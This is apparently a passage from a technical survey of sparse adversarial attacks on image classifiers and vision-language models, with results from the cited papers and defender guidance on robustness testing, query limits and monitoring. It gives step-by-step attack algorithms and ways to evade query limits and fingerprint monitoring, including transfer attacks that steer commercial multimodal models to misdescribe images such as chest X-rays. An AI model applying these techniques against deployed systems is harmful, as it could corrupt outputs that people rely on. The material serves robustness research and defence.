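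For a linear model this procedure is exact. The tester sorts the inputs by the predicted fall in the margin and takes them, largest first, until the margin is negative. No smaller set of inputs can make it negative. For colour images, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) adds up the predicted falls for a pixel's three colour values and calls the sum the add score. In a deep network this score is only an estimate of the actual fall, and often a poor one when a pixel changes by a large amount.

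How much an entry in the input can change depends on what the attacker is able to do. If they can add code to an Android app but not remove any, they can't change an entry that is already 1, however large its gradient.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

An early attack of this kind comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is targeted, so the attacker begins by choosing a wrong class t. The Jacobian is the full table of gradients, with one row per class, and it shows how every class score responds to every input. For each input i, let

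a = the rate at which the score of class t changes as input i rises,

b = the sum of the rates at which the scores of all other classes change.

The saliency of input i is then

S(i) = a × |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and 0 otherwise.

A high value means that raising the input increases the target class's score and lowers the scores of the others. Papernot and colleagues compute these rates from the class scores rather than the softmax probabilities. Because probabilities add up to 1, any gain for class t would equal the total loss for the other classes, and b would add no information.

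Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one of the conditions and scores 0. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both and gives a score of about 26.6. On MNIST the attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that is still available, and pick the best.
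3. Raise both pixels to full ink and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the model now answers t, or if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack never takes back a choice, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 images of digits classified as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5 percent of the pixels. They succeeded in 97.10 percent of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed 4.02 percent of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. Lowering pixel values instead of raising them succeeded in only 64.7 percent of 9,000 attempts. The researchers also asked people to read the altered digits. People named 90 percent of the digits correctly when up to about 14 percent of the pixels were changed, compared with 95.3 percent for unaltered digits. Above that level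 the figure fell to 71 percent, so the attack's limit is close to the point where the correct label becomes doubtful.

The saliency formula uses the rate at which each input affects the class scores but ignores how far the input can change. In the four-input example, suppose there are only two classes and their scores always change by equal and opposite amounts. The version of the attack that lowers inputs would then give D a saliency score of 0.56, A 0.09 and C 0.04, so it would start with D, the input that can do the least damage. The omission matters little on MNIST, since most pixels of a handwritten digit are blank and can rise the full distance. It matters more for photographs and tables of measurements.

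### Why the smallest set is hard to find

There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32. Sorting avoids this search in a linear model because every input has the same effect whatever happens to the others. Deep networks offer no such shortcut. Imagine a hidden unit that supports a wrong class and computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

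If both inputs are 0, the unit is off and both gradients are zero. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves it off, but raising both gives an output of 0.5. A tester who ranks inputs one by one would put these two at the bottom, though together they may be enough to change the answer. In general, finding the smallest set of changes that alters the answer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case without the running time becoming impractically long as the number of inputs grows.

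The gradient methods of the first section also don't carry over directly. The number of changed inputs provides no useful gradient, because reducing a change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Averaging two permitted attacks can also produce one that breaks the limit. If the budget is one pixel, an attacker may change either the left pixel or the right one, but the average of those two attacks changes both.

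### Pruning a dense solution

One way around the problem is to let the attack change every input, then restore those it doesn't need to change. Carlini and Wagner did this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack, which limits how many inputs change, first finds an adversarial example with a small Euclidean change. It then restores the inputs that contribute least and repeats the search on the rest until the search fails. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) explains that the attack measures each input's contribution by multiplying its gradient by the change already made. Raising an input by 0.4 where the margin's gradient is −0.5 reduces the margin by about 0.20. Lowering another by 0.05 where the gradient is 0.6 reduces it by only about 0.03, so the attack restores that input first.

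*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) builds the pruning into projected gradient descent. After each step, the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and resets the rest to their original values. This is simple, but Zhong and Liu point out that it easily gets stuck, since a pixel outside the current selection can enter only if its change after a single step exceeds that of a selected pixel.

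### SparseFool

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, replace the count with a quantity that is easier to minimise, the sum of the absolute changes. They also rely on the observation that the boundary between two classes is often nearly flat close to an image. Their attack repeats these steps until the model errs:

1. Use DeepFool, a fast attack with small Euclidean changes, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
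2. Treat the boundary there as flat, and compute the direction w in which it lies.
3. Take the input with the largest entry in w, and move it until the image reaches the flat boundary or the input reaches the end of its valid range.
4. If the image has not reached the boundary, go on to the input with the next largest entry.

The valid ranges in step 3 are important. Modas and colleagues first tried a version without them on a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It fooled the network on almost every image while changing only 0.037 percent of the pixels, but many of the new values were impossible, such as a brightness far above 255. After they clipped these to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13 percent.

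With the ranges built in, SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image tried and changed about 0.21 percent of the pixels, or about 105 in a 224 by 224 image. On MNIST it changed 1.66 percent, compared with 4.85 percent for JSMA. Modas and colleagues did not run JSMA on ImageNet because each image has more than a billion pairs of pixels to score. They also found that, on one network, SparseFool changed nearly the same number of pixels when each value could move by only about 25 of the 255 brightness steps as when it could take any value.

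The four-input example shows the drawback of this substitution. SparseFool would first change D, which has the largest gradient, and reduce the margin by 0.15. It would then raise B to its limit, which removes another 0.56, and lower A by about 0.32 to remove the remaining 0.19. These changes total 1.22, whereas the best attack on A and B alone needs a total change of 1.37 to remove the same margin. SparseFool therefore finds the smaller total change but alters three inputs when two would be enough.

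### Sigma-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, stay closer to the count itself. They replace it with a smooth formula that has a usable gradient:

approximate count = the sum over all inputs of δᵢ² ÷ (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged input adds 0, and an input changed by 0.5 adds 0.996. A change of 0.03 adds about 0.47, and the slope there makes the optimiser shrink it further. While the model still answers correctly, the attack minimises both the margin and the count. Once the model errs, the attack minimises only the count.

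When Cinà and colleagues tested the smooth formula alone, the attack changed every input a little. So at every step they reset to zero all changes smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises and removes more changes when the model's output is wrong, and falls when the output is correct again.

On two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the median adversarial example changed 11 of the 3,072 input values for one model and 32 for the other. A fast older method needed 26 and 52. On ImageNet, whose images contain about 150,000 values at the usual size, the reported medians for four models ranged from 3 to 23. These figures count each colour value separately, so an attack that alters the red, green and blue of one pixel counts as three changes.

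### Sparse projected gradient descent

Zhong and Liu separate the question of where to change an image from the question of how much. They write the change as

δ = p × m,

where p holds an amount for every colour value and m is a mask with 1 for each selected pixel and 0 elsewhere. The amounts follow ordinary projected gradient descent, limited only by the valid range. For the mask, the attack keeps a continuous score for every pixel, raises or lowers it along the gradient of the loss, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. If the attack has not succeeded and the selection stays the same for three steps in a row, it draws new scores at random.

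One version updates the amounts for only the selected pixels, which refines the current selection. The other updates the amounts for all pixels, so that a pixel that enters the mask later already has a sensible amount. Zhong and Liu found that each version works in cases where the other fails, and they run both.

Which attack is strongest depends on how changes are counted. Cinà and colleagues gave several attacks the same limits on the number of changed values, and σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 comparisons. With a limit of 100 values on one robust ImageNet model, σ-zero fooled the model on 97.7 percent of images, while the better version of sparse projected gradient descent managed 85.4 percent. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts whole pixels instead and gives attacks more steps, and the order reverses. On robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero and the 2019 projection attack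 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as the paper's standard ensemble, which combines both versions of sparse projected gradient descent with a random search. Testers who report a model's accuracy under one attack should say what they counted and expect another attack to lower that accuracy.

### Groups of neighbouring pixels

All these methods may scatter their changes across the picture. A sticker, a dirty lens or an altered lesion affects neighbouring pixels, so a defender concerned with those needs an attack that is also limited to neighbouring pixels. Zhong and Liu's mask can select the positions of small patches instead of single pixels. ATOS, which Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) present in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, lets groups of changed pixels form wherever they are most useful to the attack.

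ATOS slides a square window across the image and adds a penalty for each position:

penalty = 1 − exp(−E ÷ 2σ²),

where E is the sum of the squared changes inside the window. If σ is 0.1, a window with one value changed by 0.5 costs almost exactly 1. A window with four such changes also costs almost exactly 1, while four changes in four separate windows cost 4. The attack therefore saves by placing new changes beside existing ones. Because the windows overlap, a group does not have to fit a fixed grid. The optimisation starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty behave like an ordinary Euclidean one, and shrinks it in stages.

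Heshmati and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate for their attack on every model they tested. On ImageNet, the closest competitor was GSE, another group attack. The table gives results for untargeted attacks. Spread is the number of 8-by-8 windows with at least one change.

| Model | Attack | Success | Changed pixels | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | ATOS | 100% | 666 | 998 |
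| ResNet152 | GSE | 98.4% | 558 | 1,392 |
| ViT-s16 | ATOS | 100% | 860 | 860 |
| ViT-s16 | GSE | 100% | 374 | 1,107 |

ATOS kept its changes closer together but needed more pixels. Without the grouping requirement, and set to minimise the number of pixels, it fooled ResNet152 by changing 256 values in 98 pixels. When set to minimise the number of values instead, it changed 141 values across 131 pixels.

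Heshmati and colleagues also describe their attacks as more interpretable, based on a score for how much of the change falls on important pixels. The important pixels are identified by a saliency map like the one in JSMA, so a high score means that two methods of choosing what to attack agree. The score doesn't measure whether a person would understand the model better by looking at the changed region.

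### Shapley values

Gradients describe small changes around the present input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead compare the model's output with and without each input. In a game, players who cooperate earn a joint reward, and the Shapley value is a way to divide it fairly. *SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of physical attacks, gives the standard formula for player i among n players:

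φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S of players that does not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the reward the group earns. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is what i adds to the group. The result is the average amount i adds over all orders in which the players could join.

For a classifier, the players are the inputs and the reward is a class score. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and its score is 0 with neither, 0.1 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.8 with both. A adds 0.1 if it joins before B and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. B adds 0.3 if it joins before A and 0.7 if it joins after, which averages to 0.50. The two values sum to 0.8, the score with both inputs.

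A network can't run with a pixel missing, so software replaces an "absent" pixel with a baseline value or with typical values from other examples. The number of groups is another difficulty because it doubles with every input. Even a 64 by 64 colour image, with three values per pixel, has 2¹²²⁸⁸ groups. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for computing Shapley values, therefore relies on sampling and other approximations.

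In January 2026, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein turned these scores into an attack in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*. The attack selects the colour values with large positive or negative Shapley values and changes each in proportion to the size of its score. They say they aim to move the values that support the correct class towards a neutral middle brightness and push those that oppose it to the extremes. But their printed formula ignores the sign and moves both kinds towards the middle.

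They compared the attack with a version of the fast gradient sign method on four sets of images. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

| Images | Fast gradient sign method | Shapley-value attack |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52 | 73 |
| Cats and dogs | 98 | 89 |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 60 |
| Human faces | 69 | 98 |

The Shapley-value attack won on three small networks but lost on the much larger cats-and-dogs network, which had 66 million weights. Mollard and colleagues attribute the wins to gradient masking, in which the gradients carry little information, so a method that doesn't use them has an advantage. This explanation fits their observation that the fast gradient sign method raised the model's confidence in the correct class on some images.

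The comparison is still weak. They matched the strengths of the two attacks by eye, and they argue that theirs needs to change fewer pixels but give no count. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak baseline, and its 34 percent on MNIST is low next to the 89.4 percent that Goodfellow and colleagues had reached on a different network with a slightly larger change. A test against σ-zero or sparse projected gradient descent would be much more informative. The attack is also hard to use on large images because Shapley values take so much computation.

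### Present contribution and possible change

Attribution and the choice of which inputs to attack developed from much the same calculation. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks known attacks into interchangeable parts, one of which is a saliency map. Conversely, *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama and Tseng, 2021) uses an adversarial method to score each input's importance to a prediction.

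The four-input example shows how close the two are. If the model is linear, each input's contribution to the margin is its gradient times its distance from the baseline, and integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same answer. The table compares the contributions under two baselines with the drops in the margin that an attacker could cause.

| Input | Contribution, baseline 0 | Contribution, baseline 0.5 | Largest possible fall |
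|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| B | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.15 |

With a baseline of 0, the contributions of A, C and D equal the possible falls exactly, because removing one of these inputs and attacking it both set it to 0. B is the exception. Like the input of 0 in the first section's linear example, it does not support the correct class at present but is the most useful input for an attacker. With a baseline of 0.5, C contributes nothing and D has the largest score, although the model and the attacker are unchanged. Whether a baseline is reasonable depends on what one wants to explain, but the attacker's options depend only on the gradient and how far each input can be changed.

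This probably also explains why, in all four sets of images that Mollard and colleagues studied, colour values near the middle of the range (around 0.4 for the animal faces) had Shapley values close to zero. If the scores measure distance from a typical value, typical values will score low even where the model is very sensitive to them.

The two calculations differ even more when pixels are redundant. If two pixels carry the same information and either is enough for the model, each gets a Shapley value of half the total, but removing only one changes nothing. Mollard and colleagues give this as the reason for not simply neutralising the pixels that support the correct class, since others may still reveal the same pattern.

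The distinction also matters outside image recognition. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies a model that sets the output of power stations from readings across the grid. It ranks the readings by Shapley value and treats a high value as a sign that the output is sensitive to that reading. But in a linear model, a reading at its average would get a value of zero, even if the power stations would respond strongly to a false one. Averaging the absolute values over many states of the grid reduces the problem, because the result reflects the sensitivity multiplied by the reading's usual variation. However, an attacker can falsify a reading by more than it usually varies.

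Contributions are easier to estimate, though. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared gradient-based predictions with the true effects partway through attacks on four robust ImageNet models. For pixels the attack had already changed, predicted and true contributions had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65. For pixels it might change next, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.06 to 0.12. A tester can therefore use the gradient fairly confidently to decide which changes to undo, but should run the model on each new change before keeping it.

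## Finding the decisive inputs by querying the model or a substitute

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can't compute its gradient, but can still change an input, submit it and see whether the answer changes. How much they learn depends on what the service returns. Hiding scores and limiting queries are easy to do, so a defender needs to know how well they protect the model.

An attacker can query the four-input model from the previous section, whose margin is 0.9, with its original input values. The attacker can then move each input in turn to both ends of its range, which brings the total to nine queries. If the service returns scores, these queries reveal that lowering A to 0 and raising B to 1 would together make the model err. If it returns only the winning class, all nine answers are the same, because no single change causes an error.

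### When the service returns scores

An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the model's scores change. But an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so one estimate would take about 150,000 queries. Most sparse attacks instead guess a change and keep it if it moves the scores in the attacker's favor.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried to change the answer with a single pixel. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. Their search method, differential evolution, improves a whole population of guesses at once:

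1. Start with 400 random guesses.
2. For each guess, create a rival from three others chosen at random, by adding half the difference between two of them to the third. If their columns are 20, 14 and 10, the rival's column is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13.
3. Submit the image with the rival's pixel. If it gives the target class a higher probability than the old guess did, the rival takes its place.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop once the target class passes 50 percent.

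As the guesses gather around promising pixels, the differences between them shrink and the search becomes finer.

The success rates depend heavily on the images. Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 64 to 73 percent of images from a version of CIFAR-10 that included blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures. On the original CIFAR-10, it fooled them on 23 to 35 percent of the images they had classified correctly. On ImageNet photographs, it fooled AlexNet, already an old network at the time, 16 percent of the time. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists later versions of the attack for high-resolution photographs and pathology images.

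The search also took many queries, averaging 12,400 to 25,600 depending on the network. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a tester could try every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each at zero or full strength) with 8,192 queries, but would miss attacks that need an intermediate colour. On the damaged images, random guessing fooled two of the networks 50 and 42 percent of the time and the third only 16 percent, so vulnerable pixels are common in some networks.

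Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, allowed more pixels and used a simpler search:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them and alter the same number of other pixels, again in random extreme colours.
3. Submit the image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the model errs or the queries run out.

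By changing 50 pixels, or 0.1 percent of the image, the attack made two standard ImageNet networks misclassify 98.2 and 95.8 percent of the images within 10,000 queries. These rates were higher than those of any white-box attack in the comparison. With 150 pixels, it made one of the networks misclassify every image that the network had originally classified correctly, and half of these images took 25 queries or fewer. The search uses only the margin, so it would still work against a service that returned just the two highest scores.

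### When the service returns only a label

Without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a change has brought the model closer to an error. They can instead start with an input that the model already gets wrong because it differs greatly from the original, and restore the original values as long as the error persists. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced such an attack, now known as Pointwise, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* to test their own model. Pointwise restores one value at a time and keeps each restoration that leaves the answer wrong.

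In the four-input model, suppose the attacker starts with A, C and D at 0 and B at 1, which gives a margin of −0.55. Restoring D raises the margin to −0.40, and then restoring C raises it to −0.20. The answer is still wrong, so the attacker keeps both changes. Restoring either A or B would now correct the answer, so the attacker leaves those two altered and has found the smallest set. A different order can produce a larger set. If the attacker restores A first, the margin rises to −0.01, and restoring any other input would then correct the answer, so the search ends with three altered inputs.

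SparseEvo, a later attack, reduces this dependence on a single order by evolving whole lists of which values to keep altered. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) instead restores values in groups. Each group is a fixed fraction of the values still altered, usually between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. If 150,000 values are altered, a typical group contains 300, so a single query can remove many unnecessary changes. Once fewer than about 500 altered values remain, the method typically tests them one by one.

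The attack has three rules for choosing which values to restore next. It can start with the values that changed least, with random groups that changed a lot on average, or with values from groups it restored successfully before. A small neural network learns which rule and group size to use from how the attack is going, and applies what it has learned to the next image.

The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on two networks without special defences. To count as successful, an attack may change at most 5 percent of an image's colour values on CIFAR-10 (about 150) or 1 percent on ImageNet (about 1,500). The last column gives RLGPA's median as a number of colour values.

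| Images and aim | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA | Values changed by RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 200 | 91 | 85 | 93 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 500 | 96 | 86 | 100 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 24 | 267 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 2,000 | 11 | 95 | 99 | 26 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 2,000 | 68 | 87 | 96 | 60 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 5,000 | 80 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 60 |
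| ImageNet, chosen class | 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 45.5 | 1,750 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 20,000 | 0 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 510 |

RLGPA ends up ahead in every case, but SparseEvo is far better at 1,000 queries on the targeted CIFAR-10 task. A defender who plans to allow only a few queries should therefore test with both attacks.

Learning contributes less to the "reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack" than its name suggests. When Zhou and colleagues always used the third rule, with no learning, the median number of changed values on the targeted CIFAR-10 task was 25.5, compared with 24.5 for the full method. However, erasing the network's experience before each image raised the median to 122.5. Forming new groups as the attack progressed mattered much more than learning, since keeping the original groups raised the median to 128.

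Segmentation models, such as software that outlines lesions, assign a class to every pixel. *SegPAR* (2026) extends sparse label-only attacks from classifiers to these models.

### When the attacker uses a substitute

An attacker who can't query the target model freely can run a white-box attack on a substitute they have trained or downloaded, then send only the finished image to the target. Such attacks often transfer, probably because models trained on similar data represent it in similar ways. Most of the recent evidence for transfer involves small changes spread over the whole image, but researchers also design sparse attacks to transfer, as in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

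Attacks developed on substitute models can also fool commercial vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of nearly 100 percent against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They altered photographs so that several public image models represented them like a chosen target picture, then asked the commercial models what the photographs showed. No colour value changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

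Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if another language model scored the match between the answer and the target picture above 0.3 out of 1, a fairly low threshold. They also report a stricter measure, the share of answers that contained every keyword people had assigned to the target picture. An October revision of the paper added newer models. The table gives percentages for 100 pairs of images.

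| Model | Score above 0.3 | Every keyword | Score above 0.3, with two more substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 100 | 30 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 22 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 18 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 20 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 16 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 48 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 47 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 35 | 99 |

The near-100 percent figure is therefore accurate for steering a description towards the target, but the descriptions usually left out part of what the target picture showed. The GPT-6 models resist better than GPT-5, though the comparison is inexact because GPT-4o judged the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol the newer ones. The change of judge can't explain the whole difference, since success rates on the Claude, Grok and Gemini models were still 95 percent or more with the new judge. With 1,000 pairs of images, the rates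 for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were slightly lower, at 53 and 52 percent.

The size of the change matters more for some models than for others. When Zhao and colleagues limited the change to 4 brightness steps, the attack succeeded on at most 20 percent of images against the GPT-6 models, but on 57 percent against Grok 4.7. At the full 16 steps, people who were looking for altered images recognised only 42 percent of them. Extra reasoning gave little protection. OpenAI's o3 sometimes noticed odd patterns in an image, but its final answers still followed the target picture in 98 percent of cases.

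The attack also worked on chest X-rays, with success rates of 97 percent on GPT-4o, 83 percent on Claude 3.7 and 95 percent on Gemini 2.5. None of these tests involved a diagnosis, so they show only that such models can misdescribe a medical image.

How well an attack transfers depends on the substitute. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) explains that direct transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the public ones, so it combines several substitutes. Zhao and colleagues found that one pair of substitutes fooled GPT-4o on 91 percent of images but Claude 3.7 on only 5 percent, while another pair fooled them on 79 and 70 percent. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing attack that used a single substitute succeeded on about 69 percent of examples for two small GPT-4.1 models, but on only 33 and 47 percent for two small GPT-5 models. A defender who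 sees little transfer from one substitute therefore can't infer much about transfer from others.

### What hiding scores achieves

Hiding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Zhou and colleagues leave Sparse-RS out of their comparison because it uses scores, which contain more information than a label, but a defender wants to know how much the scores help an attacker. Both groups attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With scores, 50 changed colour values and up to 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS brought the error rate to 88.8 percent. With labels only, RLGPA succeeded on 89.0 percent of images within 5,000 queries, but needed up to 150 changed values. The two groups used different images and possibly different copies of the network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hiding scores forces the attacker to change more of the image. That helps the defender mainly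 when somebody will look at the image.

Hiding the scores also hurts honest users, because a radiologist who sees only "benign" can't tell whether the model was nearly undecided. The service could flag doubtful cases for review without showing the scores, but an attacker could use the flag to tell when they are getting close to an error.

### What limiting queries achieves

Limiting queries helps most against sparse attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. On ImageNet, cutting RLGPA's queries from 20,000 to 10,000 reduced its targeted success rate from 88.5 to 45.5 percent. At 50 queries a day, the limit considered for the hospital in the second section, 20,000 queries would take 400 days. But Sparse-RS typically needed 25 queries when allowed to change 150 pixels, which would fit within one day's limit, as would a busy clinic's ordinary use. Any limit low enough to stop the fastest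 attacks would therefore also block many honest users, and an attacker could spread queries over several accounts.

Transfer attacks avoid limits on queries to the target model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) look for the most important regions of an image by covering different parts and measuring how a vision-language model's answers change. When they built the attack using only an open model, without querying the commercial target, they reached success rates of up to 93 percent across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target itself raised the maximum to 97 percent. This suggests that an open model can predict the important regions well enough that blocking those queries would help the defender little.

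### What monitoring queries achieves

A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which the attacks above produce by design. In Sparse-RS with 50 pixels, every submitted image differs from the original in at most 50 pixels, so any two submitted images differ in at most 100 of about 50,000. RLGPA's queries differ from the last successful image by one small group of values. A service could store a short fingerprint of each image, with similar images getting similar fingerprints, and count close matches across all accounts. This would be better than a simple limit because a clinic that sends 500 different patients' scans would not trigger the check.

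This argument is based only on how the attacks work, so a service would have to measure how often the check catches them. An attacker who knows about the check could crop, shift or brighten each image to change its fingerprint, although this might also disturb the attack. Honest users also send near-identical images, such as successive frames from an ultrasound clip or a car's camera. Against label-only attacks, the service could count only near-identical images that receive different answers, since these attacks keep crossing the boundary between two classes. Frames from a steady video would cross it less often. The service would also have to keep some record of its users' images, which is a serious drawback when they are medical scans.

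Monitoring can't detect a transfer attack that arrives as a single image, so the defender has to test how well the model withstands one. They can build altered images on several substitutes, including the public model closest to their own, and submit them to the deployed service with all its usual preprocessing. Preprocessing can change the result greatly. When Zhao and colleagues compressed their altered images as JPEG files, the attack still succeeded with 97 percent of them against GPT-4o, 68 percent against Claude 3.7 and 82 percent against Gemini 2.5. A generative model that partly redrew each image reduced all three rates to 8 percent or less at its strongest setting, but that setting nearly creates a new picture, which would be hard to accept for a scan where a lesion may occupy only a few pixels.

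## Measuring how many changed inputs a model withstands

One altered image shows that a model can fail, but not how often. To measure this, a tester attacks many images, with the same limit on how much each can change, and reports the robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating the attacks with larger limits to plot accuracy against the limit.

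### A robustness test

The test has five steps:

1. Fix what counts as a change (a whole pixel or one colour value), which values a changed pixel may take, and several limits, such as 5, 10 and 20 pixels. The threat model should supply the limits where it can.
2. Choose test images that nobody used to tune the attacks.
3. Run several attacks that fail for different reasons, all with the same limits.
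4. Check each success by running the model again on the finished image and counting the changed pixels.
5. Count an image as broken if any attack succeeds, and plot the percentage that remains against the number of changed pixels.

Researchers usually use sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of the two versions of sparse projected gradient descent and the random search Sparse-RS. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the three attacks reduced one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 9.7, 14.2 and 16.3 percent when each could change 20 pixels. Together they reduced it to 8.9 percent, because the two weaker attacks fooled the network on some images where the strongest had failed.

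The choice of attacks can matter far more than that. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Network A was trained to resist small changes to every pixel, and network B was trained on images attacked with sparse projected gradient descent. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network and attack | 5 pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
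|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better gradient attack | 52.8 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| A, Sparse-RS | 45.5 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| B, better gradient attack | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| B, Sparse-RS | 73.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

A random search that ignores the gradient shows that network B withstands 30 changed pixels on at most 19.5 percent of images. A tester who ran only the gradient attacks would conclude that the figure is 72 percent.

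### Gradient masking

Network B is an example of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead attacks to them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model answers "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image changes these numbers slightly, and the attacker can use the gradient to find which changes favour "cat". Now suppose the same model returns only the word "airplane". A tiny change no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack can't use it to choose changes. But the model still classifies the same images as cats, and an attacker can find such images using a substitute model that has a gradient.

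Masking is usually accidental. OpenAI found it in early adversarial training and in defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels. Adversarial examples made to fool a different model often fooled the defended models too, even when a direct attack failed.

That result gives one practical sign of masking, since an attacker who can see the model's gradients should do better than one who can't. Another is a blind search that beats the gradient attacks, as on network B. The curve can also show masking, as it did on network B, where raising the limit from 5 pixels to 30 helped the gradient attacks by only 8 points. If an attack still fails when it may change every pixel, the attack must be flawed, because an attacker with that freedom could replace the whole picture with one of another class.

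A defence that masks gradients can still be useful. At 20 pixels, the full ensemble left network B with 35.2 percent accuracy and network A with 6.3 percent, so B's training seems to have made it more robust as well as harder to attack with gradient-based methods.

### Why the gradient mispredicts a full change to one pixel

A gradient can also mislead on models with no unusual defence. If g is the margin's gradient at one pixel and v the change to that pixel, the predicted change in the margin is g · v. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves a limit on the error of this prediction:

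|true change − predicted change| ≤ λ × |v|² ÷ 2,

where λ is the fastest rate at which the pixel's gradient can itself change as the pixel changes. Take a grey pixel with a gradient of −0.5 and a λ of 2. Brightening it by 0.01 should lower the margin by 0.005, and the error is at most 0.0001. Brightening it by 1, from black to white, should lower the margin by 0.5, but now the error can be as large as 1. The margin might fall by 1.5 or rise by 0.5. For a colour pixel, whose three values can each move by 1, the error can reach 1.5λ. (Common networks have kinks where no such λ exists, so the formula explains the problem better than it predicts the size of the error.)

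The researchers therefore measured the error directly. They stopped attacks partway, tried adding each possible pixel to the changed set, and compared its true effect on the margin with the predicted effect. After almost 1,000 steps, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On network B it was −0.29, so changes predicted to help the attacker more tended to help less. On one robust ImageNet network, even the top 0.1 percent of pixels, which were predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, raised it by 0.053.

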